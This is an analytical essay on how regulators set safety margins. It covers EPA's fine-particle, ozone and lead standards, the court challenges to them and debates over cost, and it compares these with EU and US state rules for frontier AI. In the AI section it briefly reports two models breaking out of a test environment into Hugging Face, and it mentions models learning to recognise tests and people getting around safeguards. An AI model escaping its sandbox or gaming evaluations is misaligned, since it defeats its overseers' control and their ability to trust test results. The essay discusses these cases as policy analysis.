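### The Supreme Court petitions and the February deadline

Twenty-five states and a coalition of industry groups filed separate petitions with the Supreme Court on 28 August 2026. Both the states and the industry groups ask whether EPA can revise a standard early without a thorough review, and whether it must consider cost when deciding to do so. Neither asks the Court to decide whether 9 micrograms was a reasonable limit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* does object that the limit is close to background levels that states can do little about. The Kentucky Attorney General adds that, by EPA's estimate in 2022, 44% of fine particles come from wildland fires.

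The petitioners' argument about cost is narrow. *Whitman* concerned setting a standard, while they would require EPA to consider cost only when it chooses to act before the five-year deadline. Even if they won, cost might only delay a stricter limit until the next mandatory review. Winning their argument about thorough review could have a greater effect, because EPA concedes that it did not complete such a review before choosing 9 micrograms.

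The federal government and Wheeler have each filed a brief supporting the petitioners. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in late November.

In the meantime the limit remains in force. On 17 July 2026 a federal court in California ordered EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas meet it, a year later than the Act required. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA told the states on 2 October how it would make these decisions, but also said it did not think the standard should take effect.

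Some of the decisions may depend on faulty measurements. Jones describes concerns that a type of monitor common in the South and East reads too high, and states may ask EPA to exclude biased readings. A monitor that read 5% too high would report 9.1 µg/m³ when the true level was 8.7. That 0.4 µg/m³ error is larger than the 0.3 µg/m³ gap between the limit and the lowest study mean.

### A reference point that moves

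The five decisions compare as follows:

| Year | Study average EPA used (µg/m³) | Limit (µg/m³) | Gap below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Lowest mean, about 16 | 15 | 6% |
| 2006 | Lower of two main studies, 17.7 | 15 | 15% |
| 2012 | Lowest mean, 12.8 | 12 | 6% |
| 2020 | Average of the means, 13.5 | 12 | 11% |
| 2024 | Lowest mean, 9.3 | 9 | 3% |

A wider gap has not made a limit more likely to survive in court. The 2006 decision had the widest gap, but the judges sent it back because EPA had neglected evidence from other kinds of study.

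Between 1997 and 2024, the lowest mean fell by 42% and the limit by 40%. The limit fell because EPA applied much the same rule to studies of people who breathed cleaner air, not because it decided to accept 40% less risk.

The mean pollution level in health studies can fall without any new evidence that particles are more dangerous. The country's air has become cleaner, partly because of earlier limits, so newer studies cover people who breathe less pollution. The national average is now 7.6 µg/m³. If a study of a representative group of Americans found significant harm at that average, the method would produce a limit below 7.6. States would then clean the air further, and the next study would probably have an even lower mean.

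The limit also depends on which studies EPA counts. In 2024 it used the lowest mean exposure among key American studies. The large Canadian cohort, which also linked fine particles to deaths, had a mean exposure of about 8 µg/m³. If EPA had counted that study, the same method would have led to a limit below 8.

The process would stop if studies of very clean air no longer found significant harm. That might happen because the air was safe, or because the people studied breathed such similar air that researchers could not detect a small effect. Larger studies can detect smaller effects, so the stopping point would depend partly on how many people researchers could follow.

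The lowest mean is therefore a convention, not a level that anyone has judged safe. EPA uses it because it is confident that people are being harmed at that level. Using the mean lets outsiders check EPA's work against the published figures, and EPA can update the limit as new health research appears without considering cost.

It also puts some pressure on officials. To keep the limit at 12 in 2020, Wheeler had to replace the lowest mean with an average. The judges later accepted Regan's reasons for abandoning that average. But they did not say it was unlawful, so a future Administrator could use it again.

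## What else could the margin be measured from, and does cost already decide?

EPA can learn from cohort studies and laboratory volunteers which pollution levels are likely to cause harm, but not how much harm to accept. Judges, scholars and EPA itself have considered four other ways to decide where to set a standard. EPA could choose an acceptable level of risk, limit the amount of harm, set the standard at the natural level of pollution, or stop tightening it when cleaner air would cost more than it is worth. The Act bars EPA from considering cost, but many critics believe that it does so anyway.

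### A risk small enough to accept

In 1987 the D.C. Circuit had to decide what "safe" means for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. It causes cancer, but nobody knows the lowest level at which it does so. Section 112 of the Act covers such "hazardous" pollutants, and it then required an "ample" margin of safety rather than an "adequate" one. EPA had estimated in 1976 that uncontrolled plants would cause up to twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. It made the plants cut emissions by 95%, the most the best available equipment could achieve, which would leave at most about one case a year. It later proposed going further but dropped the proposal in 1985.

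In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the full D.C. Circuit rejected both sides' positions. NRDC argued that EPA had to ban all emissions of a pollutant with no known safe level. EPA argued that it could set the limit at what the best equipment could achieve, if going lower would cost grossly more than it was worth. Judge Robert Bork wrote that the Senate had passed a bill banning hazardous emissions unless the evidence showed them to be harmless, but that Congress had left the ban out of the final law. EPA had also found that a zero limit would end steelmaking, oil refining and electricity generation from coal, and Bork did not believe Congress had intended that without a single member mentioning it.

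EPA's position had a different flaw. Its lawyer told the judges that EPA could allow 99 parts per million of a pollutant known to do harm at 100 if nothing lower was affordable. EPA had never said whether any level of vinyl chloride was safe.

Bork therefore required two steps. EPA must first decide what level is safe, considering only health. A level can be safe without being risk-free, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. EPA may then set the limit lower to provide the margin, and may consider cost and technology in doing so. If EPA cannot find an acceptable level, it must set the limit at zero.

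Only the first step could carry over to ozone and fine particles. The judges explained that section 109 ties air quality standards to scientific criteria that concern health alone, while section 112 did not list what EPA could consider. But section 109 does not prevent EPA from stating an acceptable risk based on health, and in 1990 the court only declined to require this.

Two years after the ruling, EPA put numbers on acceptable risk in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), which dealt with benzene, another carcinogen. EPA would first consider a person who breathes the highest predicted concentration continuously for 70 years. It would generally presume that this person's risk was acceptable if the chance of cancer was no more than about 1 in 10,000. It would then try to bring the risk down to 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

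EPA had surveyed everyday dangers and found that the lifetime risk of early death from them ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. It concluded that no single measure could define an acceptable risk, and it rejected proposals to rely only on the most exposed person's risk or on a cap of one cancer case a year. It defended 1 in 10,000 because the figure fell within the surveyed range, was lower than many common risks and was similar to its earlier decisions. These reasons suggest that the figure is moderate, but they would support 1 in 20,000 just as well.

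The figures also would not work for fine particles, which are much more dangerous at ordinary concentrations. In the invented region of a million people used earlier, each microgram per cubic metre causes 56 deaths a year. Over 70 years that comes to:

56 × 70 = 3,920 deaths per million people, or about 39 in 10,000

One microgram therefore carries about 39 times the risk that EPA presumed acceptable for benzene. EPA would have to set the limit near 0.026 µg/m³ to bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000. That is about a hundredth of what people breathed in the cleanest places in the large cohort studies. The comparison is rough because many of the deaths are of older people who die somewhat sooner, and because the calculation extends a straight line far below any measured exposure. Bork warned that such a line shows risk at every level "because of the rules of arithmetic". But even if the calculation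 overstated the risk tenfold, the limit would be 0.26 µg/m³, which no city could meet.

EPA could choose a larger acceptable risk for particles. On these figures, though, it would have to call a lifetime risk of about 3.5% acceptable to justify the present limit of 9 µg/m³, and no Administrator would want to announce that.

Justice Breyer's suggestion that EPA may ignore risks that are trivial in context has the same problem. In *Science and Policy in Setting National Ambient Air Quality Standards*, McGarity (2015) noted that even a one-in-a-million risk of death would mean hundreds of deaths a year nationwide, which is hard to call trivial. He thought EPA could more easily apply the idea to coughs and wheezes, because they pass and everyone has them sometimes. That might help with ozone, but not with a pollutant that EPA regulates mainly because it causes deaths.

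Oren also pointed out that EPA must decide which effects of ozone count as harm, a difficulty it doesn't face with carcinogens because everyone agrees that cancer is the harm to prevent. He added that EPA had little experience with its benzene method, because Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990 to rely mainly on technology-based standards and leave risk for a later stage.

### Two points of IQ

EPA has based one air quality standard, for lead, on an openly stated amount of harm. By 2008 its existing lead limit of 1.5 µg/m³ was thirty years old. That limit was based on a "maximum safe" blood level of 30 µg/dl, but later studies found that lead impaired children's thinking at levels below 10 µg/dl. After considering some 6,000 studies, EPA concluded that there was no recognised safe level of lead in children's blood, which put lead in the same position as ozone and fine particles.

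The agency then stopped looking for a safe blood level and asked how much intelligence children should be allowed to lose. The D.C. Circuit's *Coalition of Battery Recyclers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2010) sets out the calculation. EPA estimated that each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air adds 7 µg/dl to a child's blood, and that each of those adds up to a loss of 1.75 IQ points. It decided that air pollution should not cost children more than two points on average:

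IQ points lost per µg/m³ of lead in air = 7 × 1.75 = 12.25

limit = 2 ÷ 12.25 ≈ 0.16 µg/m³

EPA set the limit for lead in air at 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, a tenth of the old one. The loss of two IQ points applies to children living near sources of lead, such as smelters, in air that just meets the standard. Most American children breathe much less lead.

Each input involved a choice. EPA considered anything from 5 to 10 plausible for the effect of air on blood, and took 7 as a central value. The figure of 1.75 was the median of four studies, which EPA selected because the children in them had blood levels closest to those of American children today. Lead does more damage per microgram when there is less of it in the blood, so studies of more heavily exposed children would have given a smaller loss per microgram and a weaker limit. The table shows how the limit, in µg/m³, changes with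 the amount of IQ loss allowed and the effect of air on blood:

| Allowed loss | Each µg/m³ adds 5 µg/dl | Adds 7 µg/dl | Adds 10 µg/dl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 IQ points | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 1 IQ point | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

An association of battery recyclers and the lead producer Doe Run called the limit too strict. They argued that a loss of two IQ points cannot be detected in any one child, because a single test can be off by three or four. The judges answered that a loss too small to notice in one child can matter a great deal across a population. Suppose 100,000 children have an average IQ of 100, with the usual spread. About 2,300 score below 70, and about the same number score above 130. If the average falls to 98, about 3,100 score below 70 and about 1,650 score above 130.

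The companies' other objections also failed. EPA had good studies to support its figures, as well as animal experiments, in which poverty and parenting could not confound the results. Its scientific advisers and the American Academy of Pediatrics agreed that a loss of two IQ points should be prevented. Legal Planet's *DC Circuit upholds air pollution standards for lead* (2010) described the ruling as a round rejection of the claim that the limit was overprotective.

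But the judges never decided why EPA should tolerate a loss of two IQ points instead of one. CASAC had called a loss of "1–2 IQ points" highly significant and said it should be prevented, and allowing a loss of only one point would have halved the limit. The judges remarked that companies seeking a weaker limit would gain nothing even if EPA had failed to explain why it didn't set a stricter one. EPA acknowledged in the 2008 rule that public health experts had no accepted criterion for how much protection to provide.

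The lead standard is nevertheless a good counterexample to the argument that EPA can't state how much harm it accepts. The agency named an amount without mentioning cost, and the court upheld the standard under section 109. Anyone who disagrees can see exactly where EPA made the choice and how a different one would change the limit.

Doing the same for fine particles would be harder. EPA could set a maximum number of deaths per million people each year and work back to a concentration, but its estimates of deaths at low concentrations are much less certain, as it has often argued in court. Calling 500 deaths tolerable also sounds like permitting them, whereas calling two lost IQ points too many sounds like a promise of protection. The difference is mostly presentation, since a limit that prevents losses above two points permits losses up to two. EPA already decides, in effect, how many deaths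 to tolerate whenever it sets a particle limit.

### What nature puts in the air

A limit based on natural pollution is attractive because nobody can be asked to clean air beyond its natural state. The D.C. Circuit was open to such a limit for ozone in 1999, but its 2019 decision on background ozone largely excludes it. Oren observed that to adopt one, EPA would have to either show that natural concentrations are harmless, which is unlikely for a pollutant with no known threshold, or argue that Congress gave it no power to regulate them.

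EPA would also have to say what counts as background. In the 2010 lead case, Doe Run wanted EPA to treat lead sulfides as part of the background when checking whether an area met the limit, because the body absorbs them less readily than other forms of lead. EPA replied that the body absorbs them more readily over time, and that lead around mines and smelters is not natural. The judges saw this as a request for a waiver that Congress had not authorised. Wildfire smoke raises a similar dispute over background levels of fine particles, because people start many fires and influence how others burn.

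A background level also marks only the lowest limit that can be met, whereas the margin is meant to protect health. For ozone in 1997, the highest natural peak happened to fall between the candidate limits of 0.07 and 0.08 ppm, so background seemed enough to decide between them. But natural levels of fine particles are so far below the limits EPA has considered that they give it no reason to prefer one.

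### Where the next microgram costs more than it is worth

Cost can determine where to stop because it usually rises as the air gets cleaner, while the health benefit of each step may stay the same. Suppose that in the invented region a prevented death is worth $10 million, so removing one microgram is worth $560 million a year. Suppose also that going from 12 to 11 µg/m³ costs $150 million a year and each further microgram costs twice as much as the last. The step from 11 to 10 then costs $300 million and is worth taking, but the step from 10 to 9 costs $600 million, which is more than its benefit. An official who knew these figures would therefore stop at 10.

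Environmental groups have generally opposed using a cost-benefit test to set EPA's limits because they expect the test to weaken those limits. Livermore and Revesz, in *Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards* (2014), found that the limits had generally been less strict than those a cost-benefit test would produce. They called this the "inadequacy paradox" because ignoring cost was meant to protect people more. Sally Katzen, who headed the White House's regulatory review office in the 1990s, found their case convincing in *What Appears Obvious Is Not Necessarily So* (2016).

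EPA prepares an economic analysis of each new standard even though it may not use one to choose the limit. For the 2008 lead standard, the midpoints of its estimates of yearly benefits minus costs were:

| Limit (µg/m³) | Future benefits discounted at 3% a year | Discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $2,660 million | $539 million |
| 0.15 (chosen) | $3,825 million | −$60 million |
| 0.10 | $4,855 million | −$205 million |

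A discount rate reduces the value of later benefits, which matters here because a child who keeps two IQ points gains over a lifetime. The strictest limit is best at 3%, and the weakest is best at 7%. Averaging the two columns favours the strictest limit, at $2,325 million compared with $1,883 million for the limit EPA chose. That supports Livermore and Revesz's finding, but it depends on giving equal weight to two rates that lead to opposite conclusions.

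The 2015 ozone standard seems at first to give stronger support. Outside California, which EPA analysed separately, a limit of 0.065 ppm would have brought net benefits of about $6.5 billion a year, compared with $3 billion for the 0.070 ppm limit that EPA adopted. During the debate over EPA's proposal, Livermore and Revesz (2015) argued for an even lower limit, 0.060 ppm, in *EPA’s Ozone Standard Is Insufficiently Stringent, Not Overly Expensive*.

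Much of this benefit does not come from ozone, however. The same controls that reduce ozone also reduce fine particles, and EPA attributed 66% to 71% of the total health benefits to the particles. Taking them out changes the comparison:

| Limit (ppm) | Cost per year | All benefits | Benefits from ozone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 | $1.4 billion | $4.4 billion | About $1.3–1.5 billion |
| 0.065 | $16 billion | $22.5 billion | About $6.5–7.7 billion |

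On ozone alone, the stricter limit would cost more than twice what its benefits were worth. An economist would still count the benefits of reducing particles, because people gain from breathing fewer of them whichever pollutant the rule targets. But a lawyer could fairly ask whether an ozone limit is "requisite" if most of the case for it concerns another pollutant with its own standard. EPA would also have to avoid counting the same particle reductions again when it next tightened the particle standard.

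The 2008 ozone limit of 0.075 ppm is an exception to this finding, because EPA's analysis suggested that it was too strict on cost-benefit grounds. By 2015, EPA's estimates of the cost of ozone controls were much lower. The inadequacy paradox therefore fairly describes most of the limits that Livermore and Revesz examined, but health-based standards don't always produce it.

They proposed that EPA keep setting a limit on health grounds, work out a second by comparing costs with benefits, and adopt whichever was stricter. They argued that *Whitman* need not rule this out, because everyone in that case had assumed that considering cost would weaken the limits.

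This reading was ingenious in 2014 but looks much weaker now. It depended on judges deferring to EPA where the Act is silent, and *Loper Bright* ended that deference. The D.C. Circuit has since said that *Whitman* unambiguously rules out considering cost. The word "requisite" is also a problem, because if EPA has found that 0.070 ppm protects health with an adequate margin, a limit of 0.065 ppm looks stricter than necessary, whatever its economic merits. Guzy, in *Rethinking Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, warned that the proposal would lead to new kinds of lawsuits and damage EPA's credibility with judges.

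Even if Congress allowed the test, officials would still have to use judgment in choosing a discount rate, a value for a prevented death and a way of pricing technology that does not exist yet. In their 2004 book *Priceless*, the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued that such calculations obscure conflicts over values. The lead figures partly support their argument, because a dispute about how much to value children's futures appears there as a choice between discount rates of 3% and 7%.

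Officials can also remove benefits from the calculation. In its January 2026 economic analysis of a gas turbine rule, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. If EPA treated the missing value as zero, a cost-benefit test would reject every stricter limit that cost anything. Congress, however, included the margin of safety so that EPA would act despite uncertainty.

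### Does EPA weigh cost anyway?

Livermore and Revesz concluded that there is "no coherent, defensible way" to choose a limit on health grounds alone. Something else must therefore be influencing EPA, and they and many others suspect cost. Oren wrote in 1999 that scholars had been making this argument since the 1970s, and that EPA officials had admitted to looking at cost data when they chose standards. Joseph Feller made the underlying point about non-threshold pollutants in a 1994 article, and in 1995 Wendy Wagner gave the practice of presenting policy choices as scientific ones its lasting name, the "science charade".

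EPA's own words sometimes support the suspicion. When it set the lead limit in 1978, it had to estimate how much lead children took in from sources other than air, and chose 12 µg/dl. One study put the figure at 14.4. Using that figure in the agency's calculation gives:

(15 − 14.4) ÷ 2 = 0.3 µg/m³

That is a fifth of the limit EPA adopted. EPA declined to use an estimate from the high end of the range partly because it would produce an "exceptionally stringent standard". This is an odd objection from an agency that may consider only health, because it is hard to see what could be wrong with a stringent standard except its cost. EPA had also warned in its proposal that some plants might be "severely strained" by the new rule. A year later, it rejected a zero limit for ozone partly because of its effect on economic activity.

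These passages show that officials considered cost, but the general argument proves less than its supporters claim. Cost does not necessarily determine a number just because health considerations cannot. EPA stopped at 0.08 ppm for ozone in 1997 largely because nobody had tested volunteers below that level, and it set its particle limits just under the lowest study average. These conventions may be poor substitutes for deciding how much harm is acceptable, but outsiders can trace them in the record, and neither involves cost.

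The inadequacy paradox is also hard to reconcile with the idea that EPA secretly weighs costs against benefits. If it did so properly, its limits would be close to those that its economists' figures support, but Livermore and Revesz found that they were usually weaker. EPA may be leaving out the benefits of reducing other pollutants. Or officials may pay more attention to a rule's cost, which industry complains about, than to benefits they are not supposed to add up in dollars. In that case, the ban on considering costs would have made EPA's comparison of costs and benefits worse rather than preventing it.

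### Can a balance of risk and doubt replace cost?

Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant published the most detailed attack on the 1997 standards in 2004. McGarity reports their charge that EPA used science to hide the lack of any "coherent, principled account" of its choices. Their best example comes from EPA's estimates of ozone's effects on children. When EPA proposed the new limit of 0.08 ppm, it expected about a million cases of moderately reduced lung function under that limit. By the final rule, it had revised its model and estimated only 931,000 cases under the old limit. Coglianese and Marchant asked why EPA had to replace a limit that allowed 931,000 cases if it had been willing to accept a million.

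McGarity replied that such a large change between the proposal and the final rule shows how little anyone should rely on the estimates. He is right that the comparison is unfair, because the two figures come from different versions of the model, and the revised version would presumably also have given a lower figure for the new limit. Even so, EPA had no maximum number of cases that it would allow in either version.

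McGarity thinks EPA does not need one. The agency weighs how serious a possible harm is against how uncertain it is, and he complained that Coglianese and Marchant never showed this to be irrational. As pollution falls, the evidence of harm gets weaker, and at some point the remaining danger is too uncertain to make a stricter limit necessary. The Act requires EPA to err on the side of safety when it interprets the studies, but the word "requisite" means that EPA must stop tightening the limit when more protection is no longer needed.

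This is a reasonable description of what EPA does, and it explains how an Administrator can set a limit above zero without considering cost. But it doesn't specify how much doubt is needed to outweigh a given harm. McGarity's own account of the 2008 ozone limit is an unusually good test, because two Administrators from different parties weighed doubt against harm using the same evidence.

Stephen Johnson had chosen 0.075 ppm under President George W. Bush. His successor, Lisa Jackson, reconsidered that choice using only the science in his record, although newer experiments had appeared. In her notice, she described the evidence in almost the same words as he had. Both called the decision a "public health policy judgment" and said they were weighing possible harm against uncertainty.

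Johnson and Jackson disagreed about nearly everything that depended on caution. Johnson considered William Adams's experiments at 0.060 ppm "too limited" to focus on, while Jackson called them "limited but important evidence". Johnson gave little weight to EPA's risk estimates at low concentrations because they might be wrong. Jackson stressed that the estimates left out many kinds of harm and so were probably too low. She also pointed out that researchers had mostly tested healthy adults, and that under a limit of 0.074 ppm, about a quarter of schoolchildren would still breathe 0.060 ppm or more at least once while active.

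EPA had estimated how many children would lose a significant amount of lung function in a bad ozone year under three possible limits:

| Limit (ppm) | All children | Children with asthma |
|---|---|---|
| 0.084 | 610,000 | 130,000 |
| 0.074 | 340,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.064 | 180,000 | 50,000 |

Jackson wrote that the second reduction would do as much good as the first. By this measure, that was true for children with asthma, since each reduction would benefit 40,000 of them, but not for children as a whole, since the first would spare 270,000 and the second 160,000. An Administrator could reasonably have found either reduction worthwhile. Neither these figures nor the balancing method both officials used established where to stop.

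The comparison partly supports McGarity, because Johnson and Jackson differed over how much to trust weak evidence, and that is enough to explain their different limits without supposing that either was thinking about cost. It also supports his critics, because if the same method and facts can lead two careful officials to 0.075 and 0.065, cost could easily influence the result unnoticed. McGarity notes that Johnson chose his limit after a vigorous debate within the Bush administration.

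### The White House stops a stricter limit

Jackson settled on 0.065 ppm. On 11 July 2011 she sent the draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major regulations for the White House. Industry groups campaigned against the rule, and senior White House officials met with them and with environmental groups. President Obama then ordered Jackson to withdraw it and leave the matter to the next regular review. In his public statement he stressed the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered.

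This is the clearest case in which cost kept a limit from becoming stricter. Congress gave the decision to the Administrator, who had judged that health required a lower limit, but the President stopped her for reasons she could not lawfully have cited. Five health and environmental groups sued, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because EPA had only postponed its decision. The limit stayed at 0.075 ppm until 2015.

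One episode cannot show that the White House usually decides. The lead standard passed the same kind of review under President Bush, even though it cut the limit to a tenth of its previous level. Legal Planet drew nearly the opposite lesson from this, taking it as a sign of how plainly inadequate the old limit was. White House reviewers may have the most influence when the evidence could support several different limits, as it usually can for pollutants without a threshold.

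Oren offered the best defence of keeping cost out of the statute even if officials cannot help considering it. In 1979 Douglas Costle, then the Administrator, chose an ozone limit of 0.12 ppm, when environmentalists wanted 0.10 and industry wanted 0.16 or 0.20. Because the Act did not mention cost, nobody could persuade a court to overturn his choice for ignoring it. Costle also had to defend not going down to 0.10 by arguing that the evidence of harm was weak or the effects minor. An Administrator who cannot publicly use cost to justify a limit has less reason to give it much weight when choosing one.

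That defence fits the court cases well. EPA had to find health reasons for keeping the particle limit at 15 µg/m³ in 2006, and it lost in court because those reasons were poor. The defence is much weaker when the government puts off a decision. Johnson had to explain why he stopped at 0.075 ppm, and the judges examined his explanation, but nobody had to give them a health reason for shelving 0.065 ppm.

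## What do current AI safety rules measure a safety margin from?

The European Union's rules for the most advanced AI models also call for a safety margin. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, covers general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Companies whose models could cause harm on a very large scale must assess and reduce these "systemic" risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among them. The Act does not specify an acceptable level for any of these risks.

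The margin appears in a code that helps companies comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security requirements. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

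### Risk tiers and the European margin

Each signatory writes a framework that divides each major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A tier for cyberattacks might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

Before releasing a model, the company tests it, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

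The company must include a safety margin when it makes this decision. The margin has to allow for a model becoming more capable after the tests, for tests that miss some of what the model can do, and for people finding ways around the safeguards. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum size.

Suppose a company decides that a model needs much stronger safeguards once it can complete half of a set of realistic hacking tasks. Its new model completes 40%. In the past, outside testers have usually got another 8 percentage points out of the company's models, and the company expects better tools to add 5 more after release:

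40 + 8 + 5 = 53%

The company should therefore treat the model as if it had already crossed the line. In effect, the margin lowers the limit on the company's own test from 50% to 37%.

Safeguards need a similar allowance. A filter might stop 99 out of 100 dangerous requests in the company's tests but only 90 once attackers have practised, which would let ten times as many through.

In these examples, the margin protects against errors in measuring the model or its safeguards, but not against the company setting the line at 50% when it should have been 20%. The company must justify its tiers by explaining how they keep risk acceptable, but the code lets the company decide what "acceptable" means.

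CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk. It sees some protection in requiring them to set the criteria in advance, because a company then can't relax them when it wants to release a model. This overstates the protection, because the code lets companies update their frameworks and doesn't forbid them from loosening a limit. Officials would see the change, since a company must record how and why it changed its framework and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

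### When the verdict is a word

Under the code, a company can express its estimate of risk without a number, as a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a pair of judgments such as "unlikely" and "high" impact. It can also give ranges of probability and financial damage.

AI companies already use words to rate risk. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its model Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". Readers can't tell from the word alone whether this means one chance in a thousand or one in a million, and another company could use the same word for a much larger risk.

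A safety margin is also hard to apply to a verbal rating. A cautious company could raise its rating by one step, from "low" to "moderate", but the size of that step would depend on what it meant by each word. A verbal rating is more useful if the company explains what would lead it to change the rating. The code partly requires this, because companies must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for accepting a risk.

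### What the AI Office can check

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

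Companies that follow the code must also send the office a report on each model before release, justifying in detail why they accept its risks and detailing the margins they used. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act, so officials can still disagree with the company.

If officials thought the margin of 13 percentage points in the hacking example was too small, they could point to earlier models that had turned out more capable than the company's tests suggested. They would find it harder to argue that the 50% line itself was too high, because that depends on how much risk Europe should accept, and neither the Act nor the code gives a figure for that.

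The office also depends on companies for information. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

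### Fifty deaths, but how likely?

American states have passed laws on "frontier" models, the largest and most capable ones. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York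 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

This definition sets a threshold for the severity of the harm but not for its probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Both attacks would kill more than 50 people, but the law does not specify whether either risk is large enough to be "material". The limit also applies to each incident separately, so a model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of ten unrelated attacks would not reach it.

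Neither state's legislative findings explain why the cutoff is 50 people. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and New York's original cutoff was 100 deaths or serious injuries. The cutoff determines which disasters developers must plan for, and does not mean that the states consider 50 deaths acceptable.

### Developers set the limits, and states read them

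California requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" that it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must also describe how it applies safeguards and how it reviews them when deciding whether to release a model.

The law requires neither a particular threshold nor a margin below it. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no standards for these plans and "simply requires developers to explain" how they handle the risks. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (November 2026) still found no substantive standard in California law that a model must meet before release.

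A developer's own promises can still bind it. The RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the state's Attorney General sue a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a developer has promised not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, New York can penalise it for breaking that promise.

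This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a court can hold a company to a precise published limit much more easily than to a promise to "consider" the risk. Developers can also change their frameworks, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to allow a developer to relax a threshold, release a model and explain the change a few weeks later.

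New York first passed a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Attorney General could have asked a court for an order against the developer, or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

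"Unreasonable" is not a number either, but a judge would have had to decide whether a company had accepted too much risk. American courts often decide whether someone acted reasonably by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, so the limit might have depended on cost. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amendment dropped the ban and postponed the law's start to 1 January 2027.

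The European and American rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What the limit is based on | Required margin | Who sets the limit | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Tiers of model capability | "Appropriate", with no minimum | The company | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe | None | The company | Attorney General, for compliance with the company's framework |
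| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe | None | The company | Attorney General, for compliance with the company's framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | None | The legislature, in general terms | Attorney General and the courts |

### Is disclosure enough for now?

Supporters of the state laws think it may be too early to set a standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence by letting companies design their own precautions and giving the state ways to check what they report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar law in Illinois, calls mandatory transparency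 "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The argument is strong for rules about testing. A test written into law in 2025 might have been useless by 2026 because models had learned to pass or recognise it. The argument is weaker for rules about how much risk society should accept. A state does not need to know what next year's models will be able to do to decide that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster is too high. Legislators could use better evidence to identify which models exceed that limit, but not to decide what the limit should be.

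Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer in the state's AI law. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department has no similar duty to reconsider the figure of 50 people or to propose an acceptable probability.

Independent checks may become stronger. Moses reports that California has created a voluntary scheme for government-approved auditors, and that in September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification. Auditors could check whether a company had tested its model properly and followed its framework. They would still need a standard from outside the framework to decide whether it allowed too much risk.

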